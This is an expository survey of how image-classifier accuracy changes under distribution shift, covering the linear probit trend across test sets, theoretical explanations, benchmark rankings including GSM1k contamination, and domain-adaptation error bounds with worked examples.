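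Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, the main exceptions had trained on far more data:

| Model and extra training data | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-152, 11,000 ImageNet classes | 2.1 |
| ResNeXt models, 1 billion Instagram pictures | 1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), 300 million Google pictures | 1.1 |
| ResNet-101, the same 300 million Google pictures | −0.23 |

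These gains are small. EfficientNet-L2 lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where the trend predicted 8.6. The last two rows also show that the same pictures can help one model and not another, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. Models trained on images together with text gained more. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) found that only large models of this kind kept at least 90% of their accuracy under natural shifts.

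Robustness methods did better on ImageNet-R's cartoons, toys and paintings. A combination of two methods that train on heavily altered pictures scored 11.2 points above the trend. One adversarially trained model scored 22.7 points above it and also gained 5.7 points in relative robustness. So the discouraging result holds for new photographs of ordinary scenes, but not for every change in the images.

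### Most changes to training move a model along the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), the same research groups extended the comparison to other kinds of pictures and classifiers. They trained more than 3,000 models, including old methods such as nearest neighbors, which gives a picture the label of the most similar training pictures.

They plotted accuracies on the probit scale because percentage points are a poor unit near the ends of the range. Going from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors, while going from 50% to 51% barely changes them. A straight line in percentage points can also predict impossible scores. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted on CIFAR-10, with a slope of 1.69, predicts that a model with 40% accuracy on the old pictures will score −5% on the new ones.

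The probit scale replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution (the bell curve). An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. Applied to three of Recht and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models, it changes the picture considerably:

| Model | Old accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Loss in points | Loss on the probit scale |
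|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features (older than deep learning) | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ResNet | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| The best network of 2018 | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 0.45 |

Measured in percentage points, the best network seems four times as robust as the oldest method, but on the probit scale all three lose about the same amount. The smaller loss in points matters to a user who counts mistakes. However, the best network made almost three times as many mistakes on the new pictures as on the old ones, while the oldest method made less than twice as many.

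Miller and colleagues found close fits on the probit scale for shifts of very different kinds:

| Trained on | Tested on | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 (a second rebuilt test set) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes) | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
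| Satellite pictures, 2002–2013 | Satellite pictures, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife camera pictures | Cameras in new places, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife camera pictures | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

They also varied the size and settings of the CIFAR-10 networks, tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained networks on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the pictures. All of these models fell on the existing line, with an R² of 0.99 in each experiment. So if a large network stopped halfway through training and a small, fully trained network have the same accuracy on the old pictures, they also have about the same accuracy on the new ones.

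Taori and colleagues found the same on ImageNet when they cut the number of training pictures per class by a factor of up to 32, or the number of classes from 1,000 to as few as 125. The smaller training sets lowered accuracy on both test sets but didn't change effective robustness. More data of the same kind raises a model's accuracy on both test sets along the same line. The models that were off the line had all trained on data of another kind. Some shifts, such as the change from one hospital's tissue slides to another's, don't produce a line.

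### If the new pictures are simply harder

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which a line appears because the new pictures are harder. In the model, each picture has a difficulty $t$ and each classifier has a skill $s$, both single numbers, and the classifier is right with probability $\Phi(s-t)$. It is right half the time when its skill equals the picture's difficulty, and 84% of the time when its skill is one unit higher.

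To find a classifier's accuracy on a whole test set, suppose the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Being right with probability $\Phi(s-t)$ is the same as drawing a random number $Z$ from a standard normal distribution and being right whenever $Z < s-t$, or equivalently whenever $t+Z < s$. The sum of two independent normal variables is normal, so $t+Z$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2+1$. The accuracy is therefore

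$$a = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Phi^{-1}(a) = \frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}$$

Now take two test sets with means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1, \sigma_2$. The classifier has the same skill on both. Solving the equation for $s$ on the first test set and substituting the result into the equation for the second gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_2) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(a_1) + v, \qquad u = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}, \qquad v = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

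Skill has dropped out, so classifiers of every skill level lie on one straight line on the probit scale.

Suppose difficulty has a standard deviation of 1 on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and the average difficulty is 0.5 higher on ImageNetV2. Then $u = 1$ and $v = -0.5/\sqrt{2}$, or about −0.35, so every model's accuracy should be about 0.35 lower on the probit scale. PNASNet's 82.9% accuracy on ImageNet is 0.95 on that scale. Subtracting 0.35 gives 0.60, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 72.5% on ImageNetV2.

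| Model | Old accuracy (%) | Predicted on ImageNetV2 (%) | Measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.5 | 72.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 42.5 | 44.0 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 23.1 | 24.1 |

The value 0.5 was chosen to match the average loss, so that match is not evidence for the model. But the same value works for classifiers whose accuracies differ by almost 50 points, with a largest error of 1.5 points. It also gives the slope above 1 that Recht and colleagues found for accuracy in percentage points, and it predicts the same new scores as their fitted formula for classifiers that scored 60% and 80% on the old pictures. Newer networks can therefore lose fewer points without handling the shift any better.

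Recht and colleagues warn against taking the difficulty model as the true explanation. The model can fit any rising straight line, because $u$ and $v$ depend on difficulties that nobody has measured. It also assumes that the same pictures are hard for all classifiers, which is the fact that most needs explaining.

The model also does not fit the five people who labeled ImageNetV2 pictures. The least accurate of them lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. If people were simply more skilled classifiers facing harder pictures, their accuracy should have fallen by about 0.31 on the probit scale, as ResNet-50's did. For that person, this would have been a drop of about 6 points.

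Another experiment by Miller and colleagues suggests that networks lose accuracy on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set only partly because its pictures are harder for them. They tested networks trained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10 pictures without training them on CIFAR-10, which is possible because ImageNet contains the same kinds of object. Nothing in these networks' training favored the original test set over the rebuilt one. They still did worse on the rebuilt one, so its pictures seem harder for networks. But their accuracy fell less than that of equally accurate networks trained on CIFAR-10, so some of the usual loss seems to come from learning patterns peculiar to the original collection.

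### Classifiers that make the same mistakes

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, start by measuring how much different models' errors overlap. Their dominance probability is the share of pictures that the less accurate of two models gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. If a model with 70% accuracy and one with 80% made mistakes independently, it would be 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. Among 66 ImageNet models, it was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs. So a better ImageNet model mostly gets the same pictures right as a worse one, plus some more.

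To see how this leads to a line, imagine three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and suppose that each one gets right everything that the weaker ones do. The old test set then divides into four groups:

- 60% of the pictures, which all three get right
- 10%, which only the two better models get right
- 10%, which only the best model gets right
- 20%, which they all get wrong.

A new test set can contain these groups in different proportions. If the first group shrinks, all three models lose the same amount of accuracy, which moves the line down without bending it. The gaps between the models depend only on the two 10% groups. If both shrink to 8%, the gaps stay equal and the three points still lie on a straight line. The points stop forming a straight line only if one of these two groups changes more than the other.

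The argument therefore requires that the models' correct answers be at least approximately nested in this way and that the shift not change the groups too unevenly. Mania and Sra show with invented examples that neither condition is enough alone. With perfectly nested models, an extreme shift can turn accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% into 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle model 20 points off the line between the other two. With independent mistakes, a shift as mild as the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 can turn the same three accuracies into 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which makes the middle model the least accurate and puts it 16.3 points off the line. Under that mild shift, nested models could be at most 5.5 points off.

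For ImageNetV2, they estimated the size of the shift by counting how often each combination of right and wrong answers occurred in every group of three models. Nearly all the frequencies on the new pictures were between 0.69 and 1.38 times the old ones, give or take less than a percentage point. If the dominance probability is at most 5%, this guarantees that three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% lie within 4.2 points of some line.

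Real models lie much closer to the line than the argument guarantees, with a largest deviation of one percentage point on the probit scale. So the argument explains why models can't be far from a line, but not why they are so close to one. On CIFAR-10 the guarantee is even weaker, because rare combinations of right and wrong answers became up to 2.7 times as common on the new pictures.

Mania and Sra also doubt that the probit scale has any deeper meaning. On ImageNetV2, a straight line fitted to accuracies in percentage points had an R² of 0.988, and a straight line on the probit scale had 0.998. But two straight segments in percentage points, joined near the sixth-weakest model, reached 0.997. We can't tell from these data whether image difficulties follow a bell curve, because another slightly bent line fits almost as well.

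Mania and Sra's account improves on the difficulty model because researchers can check its assumption on real predictions. It also predicts that a model could leave the line if it gets different pictures right than other models do, perhaps because it trained on different data. This agrees with Taori and colleagues' finding that extra data was the main exception. But Mania and Sra don't explain why ImageNet models' predictions are so similar. The cause could be the models' shared training set, their similar designs or something else. Similar designs are unlikely to be the only cause, because Miller and colleagues found that nearest neighbors and random forests fall on the same CIFAR-10 lines as neural networks, even though these methods share almost nothing with neural networks except the training pictures.

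### A case in which the line can be proved

Miller and colleagues derive a line from the geometry of the data instead. Their example has two equally common classes, labeled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each picture is a list of $d$ numbers, $x$, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, centered on $\mu$ when $y=+1$ and on $-\mu$ when $y=-1$. (Here $\mu$ is a point in space, not an average difficulty as before.) A linear classifier has a direction $\theta$ and predicts the class from the sign of $\theta^\top x$.

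The classifier is right when $y\,\theta^\top x$ is positive. This quantity is normal, with mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert$, so

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}) = \frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

Now let the distribution shift. The class center becomes $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation becomes $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these into the same formula gives

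$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}') = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The first term on the right is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, the same for every classifier. The last fraction is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's direction and the random direction of the shift. In many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, and the cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Miller and colleagues simulated data with 100,000 dimensions, where the cosine is typically about 0.003, so all the classifiers landed almost exactly on the line. With their values of $\alpha=0.7$ and $\gamma=1$, a classifier with 90% accuracy falls to about 82%, and one with 80% falls to about 72%.

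The proof assumes that the classifiers are independent of $\Delta$. An adversary who knows the classifiers could choose a $\Delta$ that harms some of them much more than others. Pretraining on other data could also violate this assumption, but helpfully, if that data contains information about the shift. This would explain why pretraining on ImageNet changed the trend for wildlife pictures. Miller and colleagues guess that ImageNet's varied viewpoints prepared the networks for new camera angles. The same pretraining left the trend for satellite pictures unchanged, perhaps because all satellite pictures are taken from directly overhead.

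The proof also requires the data to vary equally in all directions, or at least for the shift to preserve the pattern of variation, which statisticians describe with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. For data with covariance $\Sigma$, the probit accuracy of a classifier is $\theta^\top\mu/\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}$. If someone adds independent random noise with variance $\tau^2$ to every pixel, it becomes

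$$\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta + \tau^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2}}$$

Two classifiers with the same accuracy on clean pictures can now have different accuracies on noisy ones. A classifier that relies on directions in which clean pictures hardly vary, such as fine differences between neighboring pixels, will lose the most accuracy, because the noise is large compared with the normal variation there. If the noise instead has the same pattern as the data, with covariance $c\Sigma$, the denominator grows by the factor $\sqrt{1+c}$ for every classifier, and the accuracies still fall on a line.

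Miller and colleagues tested this on real pictures. Independent noise on every pixel was one of the few kinds of damage to CIFAR-10 pictures that greatly weakened the linear relationship, with an R² of only 0.44. When they instead added noise with the same covariance as CIFAR-10 pictures, R² rose to 0.93. This is good evidence because they used the theory to predict what would restore the fit, and the prediction held for real networks, which are far from linear.

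The example is still much simpler than ImageNet. With two classes and a centered shift, a classifier with 50% accuracy stays at 50%, and one above 50% stays above it. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0% on ImageNetV2, so the formula can't be applied directly to ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The theory also doesn't explain why most natural shifts preserve the line, or why every kind of artificial damage that Miller and colleagues compared gave a straighter line on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

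### Training again on pictures unlike ImageNet's

All of these results concern models that were trained once and then tested on different pictures. Researchers also spent ten years designing networks for ImageNet, and those designs might suit only ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested this in *ImageNot* by building a dataset of the same scale but as different from ImageNet as they could make it, and training the networks on it from scratch.

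ImageNot's pictures come from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned web images. Its classes are 1,000 nouns that are not ImageNet classes, such as "cleats" and "batter". Each class has about 1,000 pictures whose captions a language model scored as similar to the noun's dictionary definition. Nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. A network trained to tell ImageNet and ImageNot pictures apart was right 97% of the time.

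Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known designs, from AlexNet (2012) to vision transformers and ConvNeXt (2020s). Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot and from 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the designs ranked in the same order on both. Their gains relative to AlexNet also matched closely. The best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets, and across all nine designs, these accuracy ratios had a correlation of 0.99 and a slope of 1.01 between the two datasets.

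The researchers knew the order in advance, so they could have been tempted to keep adjusting a network until it ranked where they expected. To guard against this, they gave every design the same tuning budget and widened the search for settings only if a network failed to train at all. Bias from the choice of designs is harder to avoid. They picked popular designs, and a design that worked only on ImageNet would probably not have become popular. So the experiment shows that the main advances of the ImageNet years were real, but it is weaker evidence about the many small improvements that papers reported.

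ImageNot also limits what the difficulty model and the Gaussian model can explain. Both describe fixed classifiers tested on new pictures, but the ImageNot classifiers learned new classes from new data. Their stable order must come from their designs and training methods, some of which seem better at learning from labeled pictures in general.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Moritz Hardt, 2025) discusses the usual criticisms of benchmarks, the shared tests researchers use to compare models. One is that researchers may overfit to popular test sets. In an article with the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts these criticisms but argues that benchmarks worked anyway, because models' rankings hold up on new data even though their accuracies don't. In this view, rankings are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. *The Benchmarking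 Epistemology* (2025), a review of the evidence on ImageNet, adds that models also rank in largely the same order whether they get one guess or five, or get credit for any valid label.

The order is less reliable for models with nearly equal scores. Of the models Recht and colleagues tested, PNASNet was the best on the old ImageNet pictures but third on the new ones, while NASNet went from fourth to first. The two models' accuracies on the old pictures differed by less than half a point. A ranking can show that ResNet-152 is better than AlexNet, but a lead of a few tenths of a point is weak evidence that a model will do better on new data.

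### Rebuilt tests for language models

Researchers have also built new test sets for SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short passages. Miller and colleagues note that models' scores on the old and new questions again lay close to a line. Those models were trained on SQuAD's own training questions, just as ImageNet models are trained on ImageNet. Today's large language models are trained on huge amounts of web text, which may include the test questions and their answers.

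Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, looked for the effects of this on GSM8k, a popular set of arithmetic word problems. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems of the same kind, called GSM1k, and kept them unpublished. To check that the new problems were no harder, they gave people 15 minutes to solve as many as they could. People solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. When shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

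Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and the loss depended on who had made the model. Nearly all Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k, while the leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did about equally well on the old and new problems. On ImageNetV2, by contrast, every model lost accuracy, and the loss could be predicted from the old score. The GSM1k losses look like the overfitting that Recht and colleagues searched for and didn't find.

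Memorization explains some of the loss. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8k problems tended to lose more on GSM1k, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. But Zhang and colleagues also found that Phi-2, which lost 6 points, still solved more than half of the new problems, so it had learned some arithmetic even though its GSM8k score was inflated.

Hardt concludes that unknown training data can make the rankings themselves unreliable, because a worse model may have "simply crammed better for the test". The proposed remedy is to give every model the same practice on the task before testing it. In support of this, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that language models ranked differently on GSM8k and on MathQA, another set of math problems, but that the two rankings agreed much better after each model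 had adapted to the task by training on the test questions without the answers. This is the result one would expect if the ImageNet rankings were stable partly because every network had trained on the same pictures.

Combined scores also make rankings less stable. Many language benchmarks average over dozens of tasks or combine the rankings from each, and Hardt notes that adding weak models to such a comparison can change the order of the best ones. ImageNet accuracy is computed separately for each network, so adding AlexNet to the list can't change which of two other networks scored higher.

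Rewording test questions can also affect some models more than others. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) measured how often models gave the same answer to different wordings of a question. Among models with more than about 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones also tended to be more consistent (correlation 0.79). Among smaller models, the more accurate ones tended to be less consistent (correlation −0.51).

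Even so, a model's score on data similar to its training data often still predicts its score on different data. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) compared ways to predict how well language models would handle computer code outside their training distribution. The models' error on ordinary held-out text was a better predictor than several measures of the networks' internal geometry.

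Rankings of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, can also stay similar on new tasks. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) ranked 25 entries on public tasks and then on held-back tasks. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.87, so about 93% of pairs were in the same order, and scores differed by 2.7 points on average. The same team wrote both sets of tasks, so this comparison is closer to the ImageNetV2 test than to the ImageNot test.

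## What does learning theory say about error when test data differ from training data?

Miller and colleagues' proof that accuracies fall on a line covers only synthetic data whose distribution they knew. Most theory of distribution shift assumes much less about the data and reaches a weaker result, an upper bound on target error. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out that Hoeffding's inequality, which justifies relying on an ordinary test score, doesn't apply when the test images aren't sampled from the target distribution. The bounds therefore add a term for how far the target distribution is from the source distribution.

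### The simplest bound

The total variation distance between a source $P$ and a target $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Now let $A$ be the event that a classifier $h$ gets a picture wrong. Then $P(A)$ is the classifier's source error and $Q(A)$ is its target error, and the two can't differ by more than the largest difference for any event. So

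$$\epsilon_Q(h) \le \epsilon_P(h) + \text{TV}(P,Q)$$

Suppose a model in a car classifies camera pictures by whether they show a pedestrian. It is wrong on 5% of daytime pictures and 40% of night pictures. If 90% of the source pictures are from daytime and the rest are from night, its source error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%. Now suppose the mix of day and night changes, but daytime pictures and night pictures each look the same as before.

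| Target | Distance from the source | True error (%) | Bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half day, half night | 0.4 | 22.5 | 48.5 |
| Night only | 0.9 | 40 | 98.5 |
| Day only | 0.1 | 5 | 18.5 |

The distance in the first row is 0.4 because the probability of a night picture rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and no other event's probability changes by more. The model's error is 35 points higher at night than by day, so replacing daytime pictures with night ones in 40% of the data raises its overall error by only 14 points (0.4 × 35 = 14). The bound is 40 points because it must also hold for a model that is always right by day and always wrong by night.

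In the last row, the shift lowers the error. If the source had been half day and half night, the distance to a daytime-only target would have been 0.5, and the error would have fallen from 22.5% to 5%. When the distance is larger, the error can increase more, but it may not increase at all.

The inequality also lets us use a model's drop in accuracy to find a lower bound on the total variation distance. AlexNet lost 12.5 percentage points on ImageNetV2, so the distance between the old and new ImageNet pictures is at least 0.125, ignoring sampling error. The people who labeled both sets lost less than one point, even though the distance was the same.

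Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) describe two drawbacks of total variation in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Nobody can estimate this distance reliably from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it counts every difference, including those that no classifier would respond to. If the target camera left an invisible mark on each picture, the distance would be 1 and the bound would allow 100% error.

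### Counting only the differences that matter to a classifier

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues replaced total variation with a distance that depends on the classifiers in use. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that a training method could produce, such as all possible settings of one network's adjustable numbers. Write $\epsilon_P(h,h')$ for the share of source pictures on which two classifiers $h$ and $h'$ disagree, and $\epsilon_Q(h,h')$ for the share of target pictures. The H-delta-H distance is twice the largest change in disagreement for any pair:

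$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) = 2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}} |\epsilon_P(h,h') - \epsilon_Q(h,h')|$$

The other new quantity is $\lambda$, the smallest combined error that a single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can reach on both distributions:

$$\lambda = \min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\,[\epsilon_P(h) + \epsilon_Q(h)]$$

Every classifier $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ then satisfies

$$\epsilon_Q(h) \le \epsilon_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) + \lambda$$

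The proof compares $h$ with the classifier $h^*$ that achieves $\lambda$.

1. If $h$ gets a target picture wrong, then either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. So $\epsilon_Q(h) \le \epsilon_Q(h^*) + \epsilon_Q(h,h^*)$.
2. By the definition of the distance, $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on the target at most $\frac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ more often than on the source.
3. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so $\epsilon_P(h,h^*) \le \epsilon_P(h) + \epsilon_P(h^*)$.

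Adding these up gives the source error of $h$, half the distance, and the two errors of $h^*$, which sum to $\lambda$.

The H-delta-H distance can be much smaller than the total variation distance. Suppose each classifier takes one number and outputs "yes" if it is below some threshold. Two such classifiers disagree only on the interval between their thresholds. Now suppose the source consists of the odd-numbered marks on a finely divided ruler and the target consists of the even-numbered marks. They share no numbers, so the total variation distance is 1. But any interval contains almost the same share of the odd marks as of the even marks, so the H-delta-H distance is close to 0.

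In the pedestrian example, suppose the developers use simple classifiers, and the rate at which any two of them disagree differs by at most 50 percentage points between day and night. Half the distance is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the best of these classifiers is wrong on 2% of daytime pictures and 10% of night pictures, its error is 2.8% on the source and 6% on the target, so $\lambda$, the sum of the two, is 8.8%. The bound for the half-night target falls from 48.5% to 37.3%.

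Developers can estimate the distance using only unlabeled pictures, by training a classifier to tell source pictures from target pictures, much as Torralba and Efros did with their 12 datasets. If the classifier is right 90% of the time on an even mix of the two, half the distance is at least 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8.

### The term that needs target labels

No such method exists for $\lambda$, because it includes the target error of $h^*$. If everyone swaps the words "cat" and "dog", the distance is 0, but $\lambda$ is 100%, because every classifier that is right before the swap is wrong after it. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues add that anyone with enough target labels to estimate $\lambda$ accurately wouldn't need to rely on the source data.

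When the target data have labels, a classifier with low error on both the source and target data gives a low upper limit on $\lambda$. In Shankar and colleagues' test, the network first trained on Instagram pictures has errors on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 that add up to about 15%, so $\lambda$ is at most about 15% for any set of classifiers that includes this network.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues tried their theory on Amazon reviews. They trained linear classifiers to recognize favorable reviews of one type of product and tested them on reviews of clothing. The bounds were useless as estimates of the error rate. For classifiers trained on reviews of books or DVDs, the distance alone was well above 0.5, the error rate expected from guessing. But classifiers trained on more distant types of product made more mistakes, so the distances were still useful for comparing training sets.

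The bound also suggests reducing target error by training a network so that its features look alike on source and target pictures. Developers do this by training a second classifier to tell the two apart from their features, while training the network to make that classifier fail. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that this can't help if no classifier does well on both distributions. Matching the features can even create that problem. Suppose 10% of source pictures and 50% of target pictures show a pedestrian. If the features have exactly the same distribution on both, any classifier that uses them answers "yes" equally often on both. Because the true rates differ by 40 percentage points, its source and target error rates must add up to at least 40%. The distance has gone to 0, but $\lambda$ has risen to at least 0.4.

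### Discrepancy

Counting disagreements suits classification but not models that predict a number, such as a distance in meters. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the distance to any loss function $L$, which measures how far apart two predictions are:

$$\text{disc}_L(P,Q) = \max_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}} \big|\,\mathbb{E}_P\,L(h'(x),h(x)) - \mathbb{E}_Q\,L(h'(x),h(x))\,\big|$$

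For right-or-wrong classification, this discrepancy is exactly half the H-delta-H distance. They also changed the rest of the bound. If $h_P^*$ is the best available classifier on the source and $h_Q^*$ the best on the target, then

$$\epsilon_Q(h) \le \epsilon_Q(h_Q^*) + \epsilon_P(h,h_P^*) + \text{disc}_L(P,Q) + \epsilon_P(h_P^*,h_Q^*)$$

The two bounds differ most when even the best classifier makes many mistakes. In an extreme case, $\mathcal{H}$ contains only one classifier, which is wrong 20% of the time on both distributions. The discrepancy is 0 because there is no second classifier to disagree with it. The bound with $\lambda$ gives 20% + 40% = 60%, while the bound of Mansour and colleagues gives 20%, the true error. In other cases, the bound with $\lambda$ is tighter.

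The new bound still includes the disagreement between the best source classifier and the best target classifier, which nobody can compute without target labels. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds the same three terms throughout this family of bounds: the source error, a distance between the unlabeled distributions, and a measure of how compatible the two tasks are, which usually requires target labels.

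### Weighting the training pictures

Under covariate shift, developers can do more than bound the target error. They can estimate it from source labels by giving each source picture the weight $w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)$, because

$$\epsilon_Q(h) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\,w(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}\,\big]$$

For the half-night target, each daytime picture gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and each night picture gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted source error is 0.9 × 0.56 × 5% + 0.1 × 5 × 40% = 22.5%, which equals the true target error. Training the classifier to minimize this weighted error fits it to the target.

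Weighting increases the variance of the estimate because a few heavily weighted pictures can dominate the average. A weighted sample of $n$ pictures is only about as informative as $n/\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]$ unweighted ones. The next table applies this formula to 10,000 source pictures and the same half-night target.

| Share of night pictures in the source | Weight of each night picture | Equivalent number of unweighted pictures |
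|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 3,600 |
| 1% | 50 | 396 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 40 |

In the last row, half of the average depends on only ten night pictures.

Weighting is also difficult for real photographs, because nobody knows the probability of a photograph under either distribution. In addition, the ratio $Q(x)/P(x)$ doesn't depend on which differences the classifiers can detect. In the ruler example, every target mark has probability 0 in the source, so weighting is impossible, even though threshold classifiers can hardly detect the shift.

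### What no learning method can guarantee

Weighting assumes covariate shift, as does much of the work on adapting classifiers. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) asked whether any method could guarantee a low target error under this assumption. Their learner receives any number of labeled source examples and unlabeled target examples. By the bound above, a small H-delta-H distance and a small $\lambda$ are together enough for success. They proved that covariate shift can't replace either condition.

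The ruler example shows why $\lambda$ has to be small. Suppose all the odd marks, which form the source, are labeled "no". The even marks might all be "no" or all be "yes". In both cases the distance is almost 0, and covariate shift holds because no mark belongs to both distributions and so none changes its label. The learner gets the same data in both cases, so it must return the same classifier. That classifier labels each even mark correctly in one case and incorrectly in the other, so its two error rates on the even marks add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more.

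In another example, $\lambda$ is fairly small but the distance is large. The source numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their label is "yes", except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is "no". The target numbers all lie between 0.9 and 1. The best threshold classifier on the source labels numbers below 0.7 "yes" and those above it "no", so it is wrong only on the 10% of source numbers above 0.9.

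On the target, this classifier always answers "no". If the true target labels are "yes", as in the source, its error is 100%. A weighted learner, which considers only source numbers above 0.9, answers "yes" and makes no mistakes. But if the target labels are "no", the weighted learner is always wrong and the ordinary one is always right. The available data are identical in both cases, so nothing in them can show whether weighting will help. (As told here, the second case breaks covariate shift. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues restore it by placing source and target on alternate marks between 0.9 and 1.)

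Covariate shift, the assumption that a given input is labelled the same way in training and test data, may mean little in practice. Two collections of photographs hardly ever contain the same photograph, so any labels are consistent with the assumption. Stronger assumptions don't fully solve the problem. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) assumed covariate shift, a close relation between source and target, and a small set of classifiers that includes a perfect one for the target. Even then, the number of examples a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

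These worst-case theorems show that each learning method fails on some labeling, but they don't show that such labelings are common among photographs.

### Why the bounds are loose for deep networks

Restricting the distance to differences that classifiers can detect helps little when the classifiers can detect nearly everything. A neural network can have weights that make it output "no" for every picture, or weights that make it output "yes" for dark pictures and "no" for the rest. These two classifiers disagree on exactly the night pictures, so half the H-delta-H distance is 0.4, the same as the total variation distance. Adding $\lambda$ makes the bound worse than the simplest one.

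*Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) explains that the definition takes the largest change over all pairs of classifiers. The pair with the largest change may be unrelated to the network that training produces. The network that distinguished ImageNet from ImageNot pictures was right 97% of the time, so half the distance would be at least 0.94 if the test used equal numbers of each. Traces of resizing, like those Saleknia and Sabokrou found, could make the distance large even between collections with similar contents.

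The full bound also includes a term for having estimated the distance from finite samples. With $m$ unlabeled pictures from each distribution and a confidence of $1-\delta$, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues give it as

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

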